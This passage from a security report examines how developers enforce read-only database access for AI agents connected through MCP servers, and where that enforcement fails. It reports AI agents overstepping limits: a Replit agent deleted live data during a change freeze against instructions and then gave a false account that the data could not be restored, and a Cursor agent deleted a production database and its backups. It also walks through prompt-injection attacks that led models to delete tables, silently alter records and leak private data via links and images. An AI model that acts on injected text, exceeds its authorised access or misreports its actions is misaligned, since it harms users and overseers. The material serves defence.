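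The sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic notes that a misled agent could send out any private file it can read if there are no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if there are no file limits.

A sandbox protects only what its settings block access to, and those settings tend to be loosened for convenience. By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project without asking, and its sandboxed commands can contact many sites that developers commonly use. Anthropic warns that any permitted network access can leak data the agent can read.

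The agent also needs to change the project's files to do its job, so a sandbox normally lets it delete them. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a forum user who missed the old deny-list complained that a sandboxed agent had deleted project files. A rule against the usual deletion command might have prevented that accident, and Cursor now has a separate setting that stops the agent from deleting files automatically. A deny-list can still protect against mistakes inside a sandbox.

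Files that the agent changes can also cause harm later. In Zed's example, an agent adds a harmful script to a project's build process. The script does nothing inside the sandbox, but it runs with the developer's full access when the developer next builds the project in an ordinary terminal.

Some of an agent's tools may run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but MCP servers run directly on the host. The shop's support assistant reaches the customer database through an MCP server, so this kind of sandbox would not restrict its queries. The server or the database has to restrict them instead, for example with a filter on SQL statements or a database role with fewer privileges.

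## Can a filter on SQL keywords tell a read from a write?

SQL looks easier to filter than the shell because most SQL statements begin with one of a few verbs, whereas hundreds of shell programs can read a file. SELECT reads rows from a table, INSERT adds rows, UPDATE changes them, DELETE removes them, and DROP removes a whole table. If the shop's support assistant only has to answer questions, its MCP server could run SELECT statements and refuse everything else.

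*AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary filter of this kind. The researchers work at JPMorganChase, and their agent turns plain-English questions into SQL but refuses nine types of statement, including INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP. They think the model is unlikely to write any of these, but the shop can't assume that about its own assistant, because the assistant reads customers' tickets.

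A filter can search the whole query for forbidden words, check only the first word, or parse the statement.

### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Instead of filtering queries, developers could tell the model which SQL verbs it may use. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) showed that this isn't enough. They studied attacks they called prompt-to-SQL injection, in which an attacker's text leads a model to write a harmful query and the application runs it.

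They built a job-listing website with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and Langchain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. For each question, the model wrote a query, Langchain ran it, and the model turned the results into an answer. The chatbot's database role had full permissions. With Langchain's standard prompt, the chatbot deleted the table of users when asked.

Pedro and colleagues then added a rule to the prompt that allowed only SELECT and told the model to refuse any request to change data. The model refused a simple request to delete the table. But when they added a fake record of the same request succeeding, it complied in all 30 attempts. An indirect attack, with instructions hidden in a job description, was just as reliable. When another user asked about jobs, the chatbot changed someone's email address and answered the question without mentioning the change.

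GPT-3.5 was much easier to mislead than current models, but a rule in a prompt still depends on the model following it. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) place the attack among older web flaws. They argue that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to an already vulnerable component rather than creating the weakness itself. On the job site, that component was a database connection that ran any query with full privileges.

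### Searching for forbidden words

The simplest filter refuses any query that contains a forbidden verb, which blocks many harmless queries. Suppose a support worker asks how many customers want to delete their accounts, and the model writes a SELECT that counts tickets containing the word "delete". The database only searches the tickets for that word, but the filter finds DELETE and refuses the query. It also refuses queries that read a column called updated_at, a common name for the time a row last changed, because the name contains UPDATE. REPLACE is one of Bogdanov and colleagues' nine statement types, but it is also a common function for tidying text, such as removing spaces from phone numbers.

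Matching only whole words lets updated_at through, but it can also let through dangerous operations. AWS's MCP server for the PostgreSQL database is read-only by default and used a list of forbidden words to enforce this. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list included SET, a command that changes settings, but not set_config, a function that does the same thing. The filter treated the underscore as part of a word, so it didn't find SET in the function's name. It also missed some function names in quotation marks, which SQL allows.

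HOL says that an attacker could use the function to defeat row-level security, the rules that limit which rows an account can see. That is probably overstated, because switching off the relevant setting makes PostgreSQL return an error instead of the hidden rows. But AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) confirms that gaps in the list might let an attacker modify data by planting SQL in content that a user later submits. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.)

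The flaw affects versions before 1.1.7. That version adds the function to the list, removes quotation marks before matching, and blocks functions that connect the database to other machines. AWS released it on 25 June 2026, ten weeks before announcing the flaw.

The same version fixed a more serious flaw involving COPY, a command for moving data in bulk. One form of COPY sends data to a program on the database's computer. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) warns that an attacker could use it to run operating system commands there, even in read-only mode. The attack requires a database that the customer manages. It also requires a role that has the privilege to run programs or is a superuser, which is exempt from most permission checks. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9 out of 10.

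This form of COPY changes no rows, so a filter that checks only for changes to stored data would not block it. COPY is also missing from Bogdanov and colleagues' list, just as deny-lists of shell commands often omit less familiar programs.

Even a complete list can fail if the filter and the database parse the text differently. In AWS's MCP server for MySQL, comments inside a statement could stop the filter from recognising it. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) lists versions up to 1.0.21 as affected and recommends 1.0.23 or later.

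### Checking the first word

A filter that checks only the first word allows a ticket search that contains the word "delete", but it still refuses some harmless reads, such as those that begin with WITH, a keyword for naming an intermediate result. The bigger problem is that it accepts any query that begins with SELECT, even if a write follows.

An MCP server from ExecuteAutomation had a tool for read queries that accepted any string starting with SELECT. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an advisory credited to Liran Tal, describes two ways around this check. The server's database software ran every statement in a semicolon-separated string, so a string could start with a harmless SELECT and continue with an INSERT. A single SELECT can also call a function with side effects. Tal demonstrated this with a built-in PostgreSQL function that disconnects another session and cancels its running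 query.

NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* (2025) lists versions 1.1.0 and earlier of the package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, as affected. OSV's record lists no fixed version. Tal recommends rejecting strings that contain several statements and restricting the server's database privileges.

The security company Akamai found similar checks when it reviewed about 300 official MCP servers. The server for the Apache Pinot database checked only that a query began with SELECT. Its maker, StarTree, later added a login option, but Akamai says the weakness is still in the code. The server for Apache Doris checked only the first part of a query. It also put an unchecked database name in front of the query, which let an attacker insert whole statements there. Apache issued a patch for Doris in December 2025.

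Databases that don't use SQL can have the same problem. In Amazon DocumentDB, a command that normally reads data can include a stage that writes the results back to the database. The MCP server's read-only mode failed to block such stages before version 1.0.12, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026).

A filter could stop a second SQL statement by refusing every semicolon, but it would also refuse a search for text that contains one. To tell these two uses of a semicolon apart, it needs a parser to find where each text value starts and ends.

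### Parsing the statement

A parser uses SQL's grammar to turn a query into a tree. The top of the tree shows the type of statement, and the branches show its tables, columns, functions and text values. The word "delete" in a search for tickets is a text value, so the filter can't mistake it for a DELETE statement. Parsing also separates multiple statements and handles comments and quotation marks correctly, as long as the parser follows the same dialect of SQL as the database. The filter can allow a query only if it is a single SELECT and every function it calls is on an allow-list.

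The table shows how a correctly coded filter of each type would normally handle five queries. A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table.

| Query | Harmless? | Word search | First-word check | Parser with function allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count tickets that contain "delete" | Yes | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
| Read that begins with WITH | Yes | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
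| SELECT, then DELETE in the same string | No | Refuses | Allows | Refuses |
| SELECT that calls a function that changes data | No | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| SELECT from a view that calls such a function | No | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The parser fails on the last query because the query contains only the view's name, while the view's definition is in the database. Few databases would have such a view. Mistakes in the filter's code are a more likely problem.

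Postgres MCP Pro, an MCP server from Crystal DBA, has a restricted mode that combines a parser with a read-only transaction. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the parser lets the server reject statements that would end the transaction early, which an older PostgreSQL server was vulnerable to. Restricted mode also checks functions against an allow-list.

In a report on GitHub, George Chen describes a gap in that check. The filter checked the names of functions among the values a query returns, but not those in the FROM clause, which usually names a table. PostgreSQL also allows functions there, so an attacker could use a blocked file-reading function in the FROM clause to read files on the database server, including any that held passwords or keys. The read-only transaction did not prevent this, because reading a file changes nothing in the database. The attack requires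 a database role that is a superuser or has permission to read the server's files.

Chen proposes fixing the filter by checking function names in the FROM clause as well. He also recommends a role without access to the server's files, which would protect those files even if the parser had another gap.

The flaw, CVE-2026-85620, appears to be unpatched. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* rates its severity 9.2 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.3.0 as affected. According to Callahan's *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (2026), a proposed fix was awaiting review on 5 September 2026. On 2 December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) still listed no fixed version and no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw.

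A parser can also help change a query instead of refusing it. Pedro and colleagues wrote software that replaced each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query for the current user's rows. If the chatbot asked for everyone's email address, the database returned only the user's own. This rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average and stopped both attacks in their study that read other people's data. It would suit a chatbot that serves one customer at a time, but the shop's support workers need to see tickets from many customers.

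### Why database privileges must decide

Parsing the query avoids the false alarms caused by text values and closes the gaps caused by semicolons, comments and quotation marks. But it can't show what a function does, because the function's code is outside the query. The filter has to rely on a list of function names that someone considered safe, and a developer can later change what a function does without changing its name.

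The database checks privileges when it runs the query. If a role has no permission to read the server's files, PostgreSQL blocks the file-reading function wherever it appears. The COPY and Postgres MCP Pro flaws could be exploited only through a role with far more power than a support assistant should have. Giving the assistant a separate role would also limit the damage in Tal's example, because PostgreSQL normally lets an ordinary role disconnect only its own sessions, not those of the shop's website.

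AWS gives similar advice for its PostgreSQL and MySQL servers. It calls the MySQL server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the database user's permissions set the effective boundary. This advice also shifts responsibility to customers, but it is technically sound. Crystal DBA's documentation calls a read-only database user "a good approach" but says many people find it cumbersome. It takes some work to set up, but its protection doesn't depend on the filter covering every form of a query.

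A filter is still useful as a second check, and AWS recommends using both a filter and restricted privileges. Privileges have limits too. Pedro and colleagues found that restricting the chatbot's role to SELECT stopped all four attacks that altered or deleted records, but neither of the two that read other people's data.

Flaws in the database can also let an attacker bypass privilege limits. *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes ways to run code on database servers. According to *MySQL ошиблась всего на один байт. Его превратили в полноценный RCE* (Antipov, 2026), an account with almost no rights may be enough to take over a server completely. The shop therefore needs to install database security updates even if it carefully restricts the role.

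## What does a read-only transaction guarantee, and where must it be enforced?

In a read-only transaction, the database blocks a change when a query attempts it, even if the change comes from a function called by a view. An SQL filter relies on predicting what a query will do from the query's text.

### Begin, commit and rollback

A transaction is a group of statements that a database applies together or not at all. A program opens one with BEGIN, sends its statements, and ends it with COMMIT, which makes the changes permanent, or ROLLBACK, which discards them. Suppose the shop refunds a customer by reducing its own balance and then increasing the customer's store credit. If the program crashes between the two statements, the database undoes the first statement, so no money disappears.

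In PostgreSQL, a transaction can change data unless the program declares it read-only. An MCP server that should only read can therefore wrap every query the model writes in the same five steps:

1. The server takes an open connection to the database.
2. It begins a read-only transaction.
3. It sends the model's query, and the database runs it or returns an error.
4. It passes the rows or the error to the model as a tool result.
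5. It rolls the transaction back.

The rollback closes the transaction and undoes the small changes that a read-only transaction allows, such as a changed setting. In the support ticket example, the misled model's attempt to post private records fails at the third step.

### What PostgreSQL refuses and what it permits

According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a page of the database's documentation, a read-only transaction refuses:

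- INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM (which loads rows in bulk), unless they write to a temporary table;
- every CREATE, ALTER and DROP command;
- TRUNCATE, which empties a table, COMMENT, which attaches a description to one, and GRANT and REVOKE, which change privileges;
- EXPLAIN ANALYZE and EXECUTE, if the command they would run is one of those above.

The exception for temporary tables matters little here. They disappear when the connection closes, and the program must have created them beforehand because a read-only transaction cannot create one.

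The same page warns that this mode "does not prevent all writes to disk". It is a rule about the contents and structure of the database, so it leaves an attacker several other things to try. A read-only transaction still lets a query:

- read any table that the database role can read, including the payment records;
- change settings for the session;
- run some maintenance commands, which reorganise stored data without altering its content;
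- call functions that act on something other than a table, such as the one that disconnects another session;
- change data in a different database, if an extension provides a link to it.

Rolling back doesn't help with the last two. A disconnected session stays disconnected, and the other database has its own transaction, which may already have committed.

### An accident that the wrapper is meant to prevent

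The wrapper is also useful when nobody is attacking. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building applications with AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database. It did this during a freeze on all changes and against explicit instructions to wait for human approval.

The freeze didn't stop the agent's commands from running, so it was presumably an instruction to the model and not a restriction on its access. If every query to the live database had run in a read-only transaction, the database would have enforced the freeze whatever commands the agent issued, provided the agent had no other access to it.

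Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier data, but he did. The agent also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but its account of its own motives deserves little trust, since it was wrong about something so easy to check. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode, better tools for restoring data, and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. Separation goes further than a read-only transaction because an agent working on new code then has no connection to the live data.

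A read-only transaction restricts only the SQL statements that run inside it, so it can't stop an agent from deleting data by other means. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. Backups are normally stored outside the database, so an agent that can delete them probably has some other form of access, such as control of the company's hosting account.

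### How queries escaped from the reference server

In November 2024, Anthropic released a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL to show developers how to connect a model to a database. It enforced read-only access using only the five-step wrapper. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (August 2025) explains how a query could escape the read-only transaction.

The fault was in the third step, where the server passed the model's text to a database library that accepts several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. The first statement could therefore be a commit, which closed the read-only transaction. PostgreSQL then ran the remaining statements outside it, with all the privileges of the server's database role. If those privileges allowed it, the statements could delete every table. The rollback in the fifth step came too late to undo them and produced only a warning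 that no transaction was in progress.

PostgreSQL had enforced the read-only restriction correctly, but the restriction lasts only until the transaction ends. The mistake was to let the model's text end the transaction. An attacker could exploit this without access to the server by making the model pass on a query as written, which an injection in a support ticket might do.

Datadog Security Labs describes the flaw as ordinary SQL injection. The usual fix, a parameterised query, would defeat the purpose of a server built to run whatever query the model writes, so the researchers fixed the flaw with two other changes.

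One defence was to send the query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL parses before running and limits to a single statement. The query could still be a single COMMIT, but nothing could follow it in the same call.

The other was to close the connection after every call. The original server reused a pool of open connections, which saves time but lets any change one query makes to a connection affect the next query.

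#### Why a restricted role did not fully solve the problem

Datadog's researchers recommend a database role with few privileges in any case. Such a role would have stopped the query from deleting tables even after it escaped from the transaction. But it would not have protected the shared connection's settings, because ordinary roles can change many of them.

To demonstrate this, the researchers ended the transaction early and then set a time limit of one millisecond on every statement. Later queries on that connection failed if they took longer, even if they came from a different user. The setting lasted until the server discarded the connection, by default after ten idle seconds. On a busy support desk, a connection might go all morning without being idle that long. An attacker without permission to change any rows could therefore have stopped the assistant from working.

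The same thing can happen by accident. Brown, in *Poisoned Postgres connection pools*, describes a customer of the database company PlanetScale whose program needed read-only access for one kind of request. The program made the whole session read-only instead of a single transaction. The connection pool then gave the same connection to other requests, and their legitimate writes failed. Brown's quick fix is to run a command that resets the connection. His lasting fix is to correct the program, preferably by sending its reads to a separate copy of the database.

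#### A repair that most users never received

An independent researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic eight days after the server's release. Datadog reported it again on 1 April 2025, with a patch. Zed, which maintained its own version of the server, received and released the patch on 9 April. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May but archived the project that day without publishing a corrected package, so anyone who installed the server in the usual way still got the vulnerable version.

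The npm package had 21,000 downloads a week when Datadog published its findings. By April 2026 it had 61,057 a week, according to Socket's package-tracking page, *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*. Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* gives monthly figures that rise from 100,059 in November 2025 to 312,391 in April 2026. Pauly sells a competing product, but the two sets of figures are broadly consistent. The download figures don't show how many databases are at risk, because they include automated builds and short experiments, and some users will have connected the server through a role that can't change anything.

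### Who can lift the restriction?

The reference server had only one restriction, and the model could remove it with its own text. A developer or administrator can put a restriction in several other places, which differ in who can lift it. In the table, a read replica is a second database server that continuously copies changes from the main one.

| Where the restriction is | Who can lift it | What it misses |
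|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the MCP server | The server's developer, or a query that exploits a flaw in the wrapper | Queries that reach the database by another route |
| Session setting | Normally anyone who can run SQL on the connection | A query that switches the setting off first |
| Database role | A database administrator | Functions that run with someone else's privileges, and differences between programs that share the role |
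| Read replica | Whoever manages the database servers | Effects outside the database, and all writes if the replica becomes the main server |
| Check outside the server process | Whoever manages the host computer | Operations that the check can't recognise |

#### Session settings

PostgreSQL can make new transactions read-only by default, either for one session or for every session that a particular role opens, but the client can override the default. Lane (2014), a long-standing PostgreSQL developer, explained this in *Creating a role with read only privileges* to someone who had created a viewing account this way. He said that a single command would restore write access, and that the default might prevent accidental changes but was "certainly no form of security restriction". The user had written in because the account could no longer change its own password, and Lane's answer was to switch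 the setting off first.

CockroachDB, a database that accepts much of the same SQL, has an MCP server with such a default. The server also offers the model only read tools unless the operator enables writing. Cockroach Labs, its maker, still tells customers that "SQL grants are the permission boundary", where a grant is a privilege an administrator has given a role. The documentation explains that this is because the server can't distinguish a tool call the user intended from one that malicious content induced. If the operator enables the write tools, an injection can trigger them too, but only for operations the role's grants allow.

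A read-only session setting can protect a database from writes if the client can't reverse it. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes such a setting for Google's hosted PostgreSQL databases and suggests using it for MCP tools, among other uses. If an operator sets it to "locked" in the connection details, the session stays read-only until it ends, so an attacker couldn't gain write access by committing a transaction early.

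Google's setting also blocks operations that an ordinary read-only transaction allows. These include links to other databases and built-in functions with side effects, such as the one that disconnects other sessions. However, the setting also blocks every function that the customer has written in one of PostgreSQL's procedural languages, even if it is harmless, unless an administrator enables the handler that runs functions in that language. Google provides an extension that enables the handlers for two of these languages.

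A server with this kind of lock could safely accept several statements at once. The read-only query tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* accepts a sequence of statements in a single call. Whether this is dangerous depends on the privileges of the database user, which the tool inherits, and on whether any statement can restore write access.

#### Database roles

A role's privileges apply to every statement it runs, inside or outside a transaction, and the role can't extend them itself. *Read-only PostgreSQL for AI*, from the makers of pREST, a tool that gives programs web access to a database, lists the privileges an agent needs: to connect, to use the schemas (named groups of tables) it will browse, and to run SELECT on chosen tables. The administrator should withhold INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE and all commands that alter the database's structure.

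pREST calls the role a "durable safety net", because its own MCP tools only read but another interface on the same server may allow writes. It also mentions an optional rule that lets the agent read any table created later. This is convenient, but a developer who adds a table of private records would then expose it to the agent without deciding to.

A role with only SELECT can still cause a write by calling a function that runs with its owner's privileges. PostgreSQL lets developers create such functions, and any role may call a new one unless someone has restricted it. If the shop's developers wrote one to close tickets, the assistant could probably use it. A read-only transaction would block that write, because its restriction also applies to statements inside functions. The role would block an ordinary write by a query that had escaped from the transaction, so it makes sense to use both.

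#### Read replicas

PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes the database's strictest built-in read-only option, which is to run queries on a replica. A replica never assigns the transaction numbers that changes require, so no client can switch it to read-write mode. It refuses writes even to temporary tables, and it refuses some operations that an ordinary read-only transaction allows, such as sending notifications to other programs. A query that escaped the wrapper would still be running on a server that can't accept its changes.

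Replicas have drawbacks, though. Changes take time to arrive, so a summary of the morning's tickets might omit one a customer just filed. A long query can also conflict with an incoming change, such as when an administrator on the main server drops a table the query is reading. The replica can delay the change for a while, but eventually it cancels the query.

A replica's protection also has gaps. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a query on a replica can still write to a remote database through a link, and functions can still act outside the database. If the main server fails and the replica takes its place, existing connections stay open and can start read-write transactions. An assistant could then delete tickets even though nobody had changed its configuration. The account it uses on the replica should therefore have restricted privileges as well.

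### Checking queries from outside the server

A separate role for each MCP server works only if somebody creates it. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that setup instructions for these servers often call for much more access than that. From 10,862 records of MCP servers in two public collections, they identified 272 that work with SQL databases and retrieved the code of 254.

For each server, they compared the privileges specified in its setup instructions with the operations in its code. They sorted both into three classes: reading, changing data, and administration, which includes changing the database structure. In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers specified full administrative privileges, although the code for 31 of them contained only SELECT and INSERT operations. One server's instructions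 recommended a superuser account, although its code only read three metadata tables.

The figure of 81.5% may be somewhat too high. Many servers offer a general query tool, for which the model writes SQL at runtime. Ma and colleagues could not count these operations, so some of these servers may need more authority than is apparent from their code. The survey also covers what is requested in the instructions, which a careful administrator can ignore. Even so, a superuser account is hard to justify for reading metadata.

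Ma and colleagues also found working passwords or other database credentials in the code of 46 servers (18.1%). Anyone who copies one can bypass the server's wrapper and connect directly to the database, if the network allows it.

#### The rule and how MAP applies it

When several servers share a database account, the database can't distinguish between them, so a reporting tool has the same privileges as a maintenance tool even if only the maintenance tool needs to delete tables. A wrapper inside the reporting tool could block deletions, but it would fail if an attacker took over the tool. Ma and colleagues' system, MAP, therefore puts the check in the operating system of the computer that runs the servers.

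An administrator gives each server process p a ceiling P(p), the highest class of operation it may perform. The classes have a fixed order, with reading lowest and administration highest. If C(m) is the class of an outgoing database message m, the rule is

Allow(p, m) if and only if C(m) ≤ P(p).

If the support assistant's server has a read-only ceiling, MAP allows a SELECT. It blocks an INSERT, even from an account with full administrative power, because data changes are above that ceiling.

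When a process tries to send data over the network, MAP checks whether the process has a ceiling and the data is going to a known database. If so, it finds the SQL in the message and reads the first keyword. If the keyword's class is above the ceiling, the send fails and the server receives an error. The database still applies its own privileges to queries that pass, so MAP can only reduce what an account can do.

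#### Tests and costs

Ma and colleagues first sent 2,000 queries to MySQL and PostgreSQL databases, and MAP classified every one correctly. They then turned to the 254 servers from the survey. Only 123 would run, because the others had incomplete code or needed services the researchers didn't have. The legitimate operations they tried on those 123 continued to work.

The researchers tested MAP's containment on 33 working servers whose instructions called for full access, and on 31 with credentials in their code. MAP blocked every injected operation that exceeded a server's permission ceiling. In the second group, the researchers tried to change data and delete tables through servers limited to read-only access, in some cases using a valid administrator's password. None of these attempts reached the database.

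MAP added 28 microseconds (4.4%) to the average query. Latency at the 99th percentile rose by 725 microseconds (39.6%), and median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 queries per second to 1,225. A support worker who waits seconds for a model's reply would not notice the difference, but it could matter on a heavily loaded server.

#### What MAP misses

MAP classifies a query by its first keyword, so, like SQL filters that check only the first word, it lets through queries that call functions with side effects or contain a second statement. The 2,000 test queries varied in spacing and capitalisation but, as far as the paper describes them, included neither kind.

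A command with an unfamiliar first keyword counts as administration. This cautious rule would have blocked the attack on the reference server, because the attack string began with a commit. Taken literally, it would also block the command that opens a read-only transaction, so a server limited to reading could not use the wrapper. Ma and colleagues report no such problem on the 123 servers. Perhaps the prototype makes an exception, or perhaps none of the servers they limited to reading opened transactions this way.

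Messages that MAP can't decode go through unchecked. The paper reports tests with the simplest kind of query message in each database. PostgreSQL clients send prepared statements in a different kind of message, so MAP may not inspect queries from the repaired reference server at all. Encryption is probably another obstacle, because a server usually encrypts its messages before handing them to the operating system. CockroachDB's MCP server requires encryption by default. Ma and colleagues assumed that the MCP server and the database run on the same computer, where unencrypted connections are more common, but a shop that rents a hosted database has them on separate computers.

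The ceilings also apply to individual processes, so a new process that a server starts doesn't inherit the server's ceiling. MAP checks the new process only if it matches the administrator's description of a known server. This weakens the protection against an attacker who has completely taken over the server, a case MAP is meant to handle. It matters less for prompt injection, where the attacker can usually influence only the queries.

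Ma and colleagues accept that a separate account with minimal privileges for each server "remains a strong baseline". This is the better first step for the shop, which controls its own database, because the database applies those privileges to every statement, however it arrives. MAP makes more sense for an administrator whose servers must share one account.

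## What can an injected instruction still do when the model can only read?

Security engineers commonly sort harm to a system into three kinds. Integrity fails when someone changes data without permission, confidentiality fails when data reaches someone who shouldn't have it, and availability fails when the service stops working. *Trust No AI* (2024) sorts prompt injection attacks the same way.

A correctly enforced read-only transaction mainly protects integrity. In the support ticket example, it blocks the reply to the customer but not the query for the private records. It also blocks some attacks on availability, such as deleting the ticket table, but not a query that reads enough data to slow everything else down.

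### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an injected support ticket could leak private data through Supabase's MCP server. In their scenario, a developer asks Cursor's agent to list the latest tickets. One ticket contains instructions that make the agent read a private table of integration tokens (keys that let programs use other services) and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read. Willison notes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this one MCP server gave the agent everything the attack needed.

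Supabase's read-only mode runs queries as a database user that can't write, and turns off other tools that make changes, such as creating projects or deploying code. This would have stopped the agent from posting the tokens in the ticket, but the agent could still have read them. Willison warned of "enormous risk" even in this mode.

The tokens could instead leak through the agent's answer, which includes what the agent reads. This is harmless if the only person who sees the answer already has access to the table. But if the shop's assistant drafted replies to customers, the answer could go straight to the attacker. The agent may also have tools from other MCP servers, and one that sends email or opens web pages could leak the tokens without writing to the database.

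Supabase replied in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer leak through its MCP server and that the server does not bypass row-level security. The second claim is only narrowly true. The database enforces row-level security, which limits the rows an account can see, but the agent in the demonstration used an account exempt from those limits.

Supabase had already tried to make injections less effective by wrapping query results in a warning not to follow any commands inside them. It tested this on weaker models and also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These guardrails reduced the risk but did not remove it, so Supabase now advises customers never to connect an agent directly to live production data. It recommends using development copies or anonymised data instead. This works for developers building an application, but a support assistant needs access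 to the real tickets.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

He considers the ways to send data out "almost limitless", since a web request, an image that loads automatically or a link for the user to click can all carry it. Companies usually fix a reported leak by blocking the method it used. That doesn't protect people who combine tools from several companies, because no single company controls the combination.

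Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no access to private data could still delete something or send abusive messages.

It also leaves out how well the model resists injection. After the commissioned test in which no attack got past Claude Code's auto mode, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions include running a malicious program as a routine step before testing. The trifecta is best read as a list of necessary conditions for this kind of theft. Removing one prevents the theft, but whether an agent with all three leaks data depends on the model and the attacker.

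Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions other than theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web (A) and knows the user's private details (B). To limit C, the assistant asks the user to confirm every booking and opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. An agent can switch between pairs during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

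Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties as safe. Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data, and that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Meta has since reworded the diagram. The rule's effectiveness also depends on the supervision it falls back on. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and in Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

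A read-only transaction removes only half of property C for the shop's assistant, which can't change the database but may still be able to communicate externally.

### Leaks from assistants that could only read

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, could read a user's emails and files but could not send email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could still extract data. The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about their work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then wrote an answer that included an image whose web address contained private data. The chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

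Several defences failed in turn. An injection classifier missed the email, which read like an ordinary business request. A filter that removed external links from answers missed one standard link format. The chat window loaded images only from approved sites, but one of them was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request.

Aim Labs discovered the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while NVD rated it 7.5.

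Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as such a case, because researchers had already shown similar leaks. EchoLeak required no click, whereas in an earlier Copilot flaw, which *Trust No AI* says Microsoft fixed in July 2024, the stolen data went into a link that the user had to click.

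A leak in July 2026 shows that an attacker can extract private data through a model's choice of links. Claude's page-reading tool could not open addresses that the model had composed, so an injection could not tell Claude to add private data to a web address and open it. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out what it remembered about the user by following those links. The site's owner could read the user's name, home city and employer from the order of the requests. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

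Each request used an address that the attacker had prepared and contained no private text, so a filter that searches outgoing requests for private data would find nothing. The choice of link conveyed the information, and one choice among 26 links carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

### False answers and costly queries

An injection can also do harm through the assistant's answer. Suppose a ticket makes the assistant report that a manager has approved a £400 refund. The support worker believes the summary and issues the refund through the shop's ordinary software. The assistant has changed nothing, and every query it ran was harmless. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) gives a similar example in which a merchant's product description causes agents to misreport competitors' prices.

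Blocking every way for data to leave the system doesn't help here, because the attacker doesn't need to get any data back. The shop could display the refund's status directly from the database next to the summary, so the worker doesn't have to rely on the model for that fact. This works only for facts stored in a field the attacker can't edit. It wouldn't help much with a misleading summary of a long complaint.

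A read-only query can still make the database slow or unavailable if it requires too much computation. If the ticket table has 100,000 rows, a query that pairs every ticket with every other produces about 10 billion pairs. Limiting the number of rows returned may not help, because the database may have to count or sort all the pairs before it returns the first row.

A time limit is more effective, but Datadog's researchers showed that a query can change a limit set on the connection. The MCP server should therefore time queries itself and cancel slow ones. It also needs to limit how many queries run at once, since many quick queries can overload a database just as one slow query can. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers and colleagues suggest having the database cap the size of intermediate results, which would catch the 10 billion pairs earlier, but they leave this as future work.

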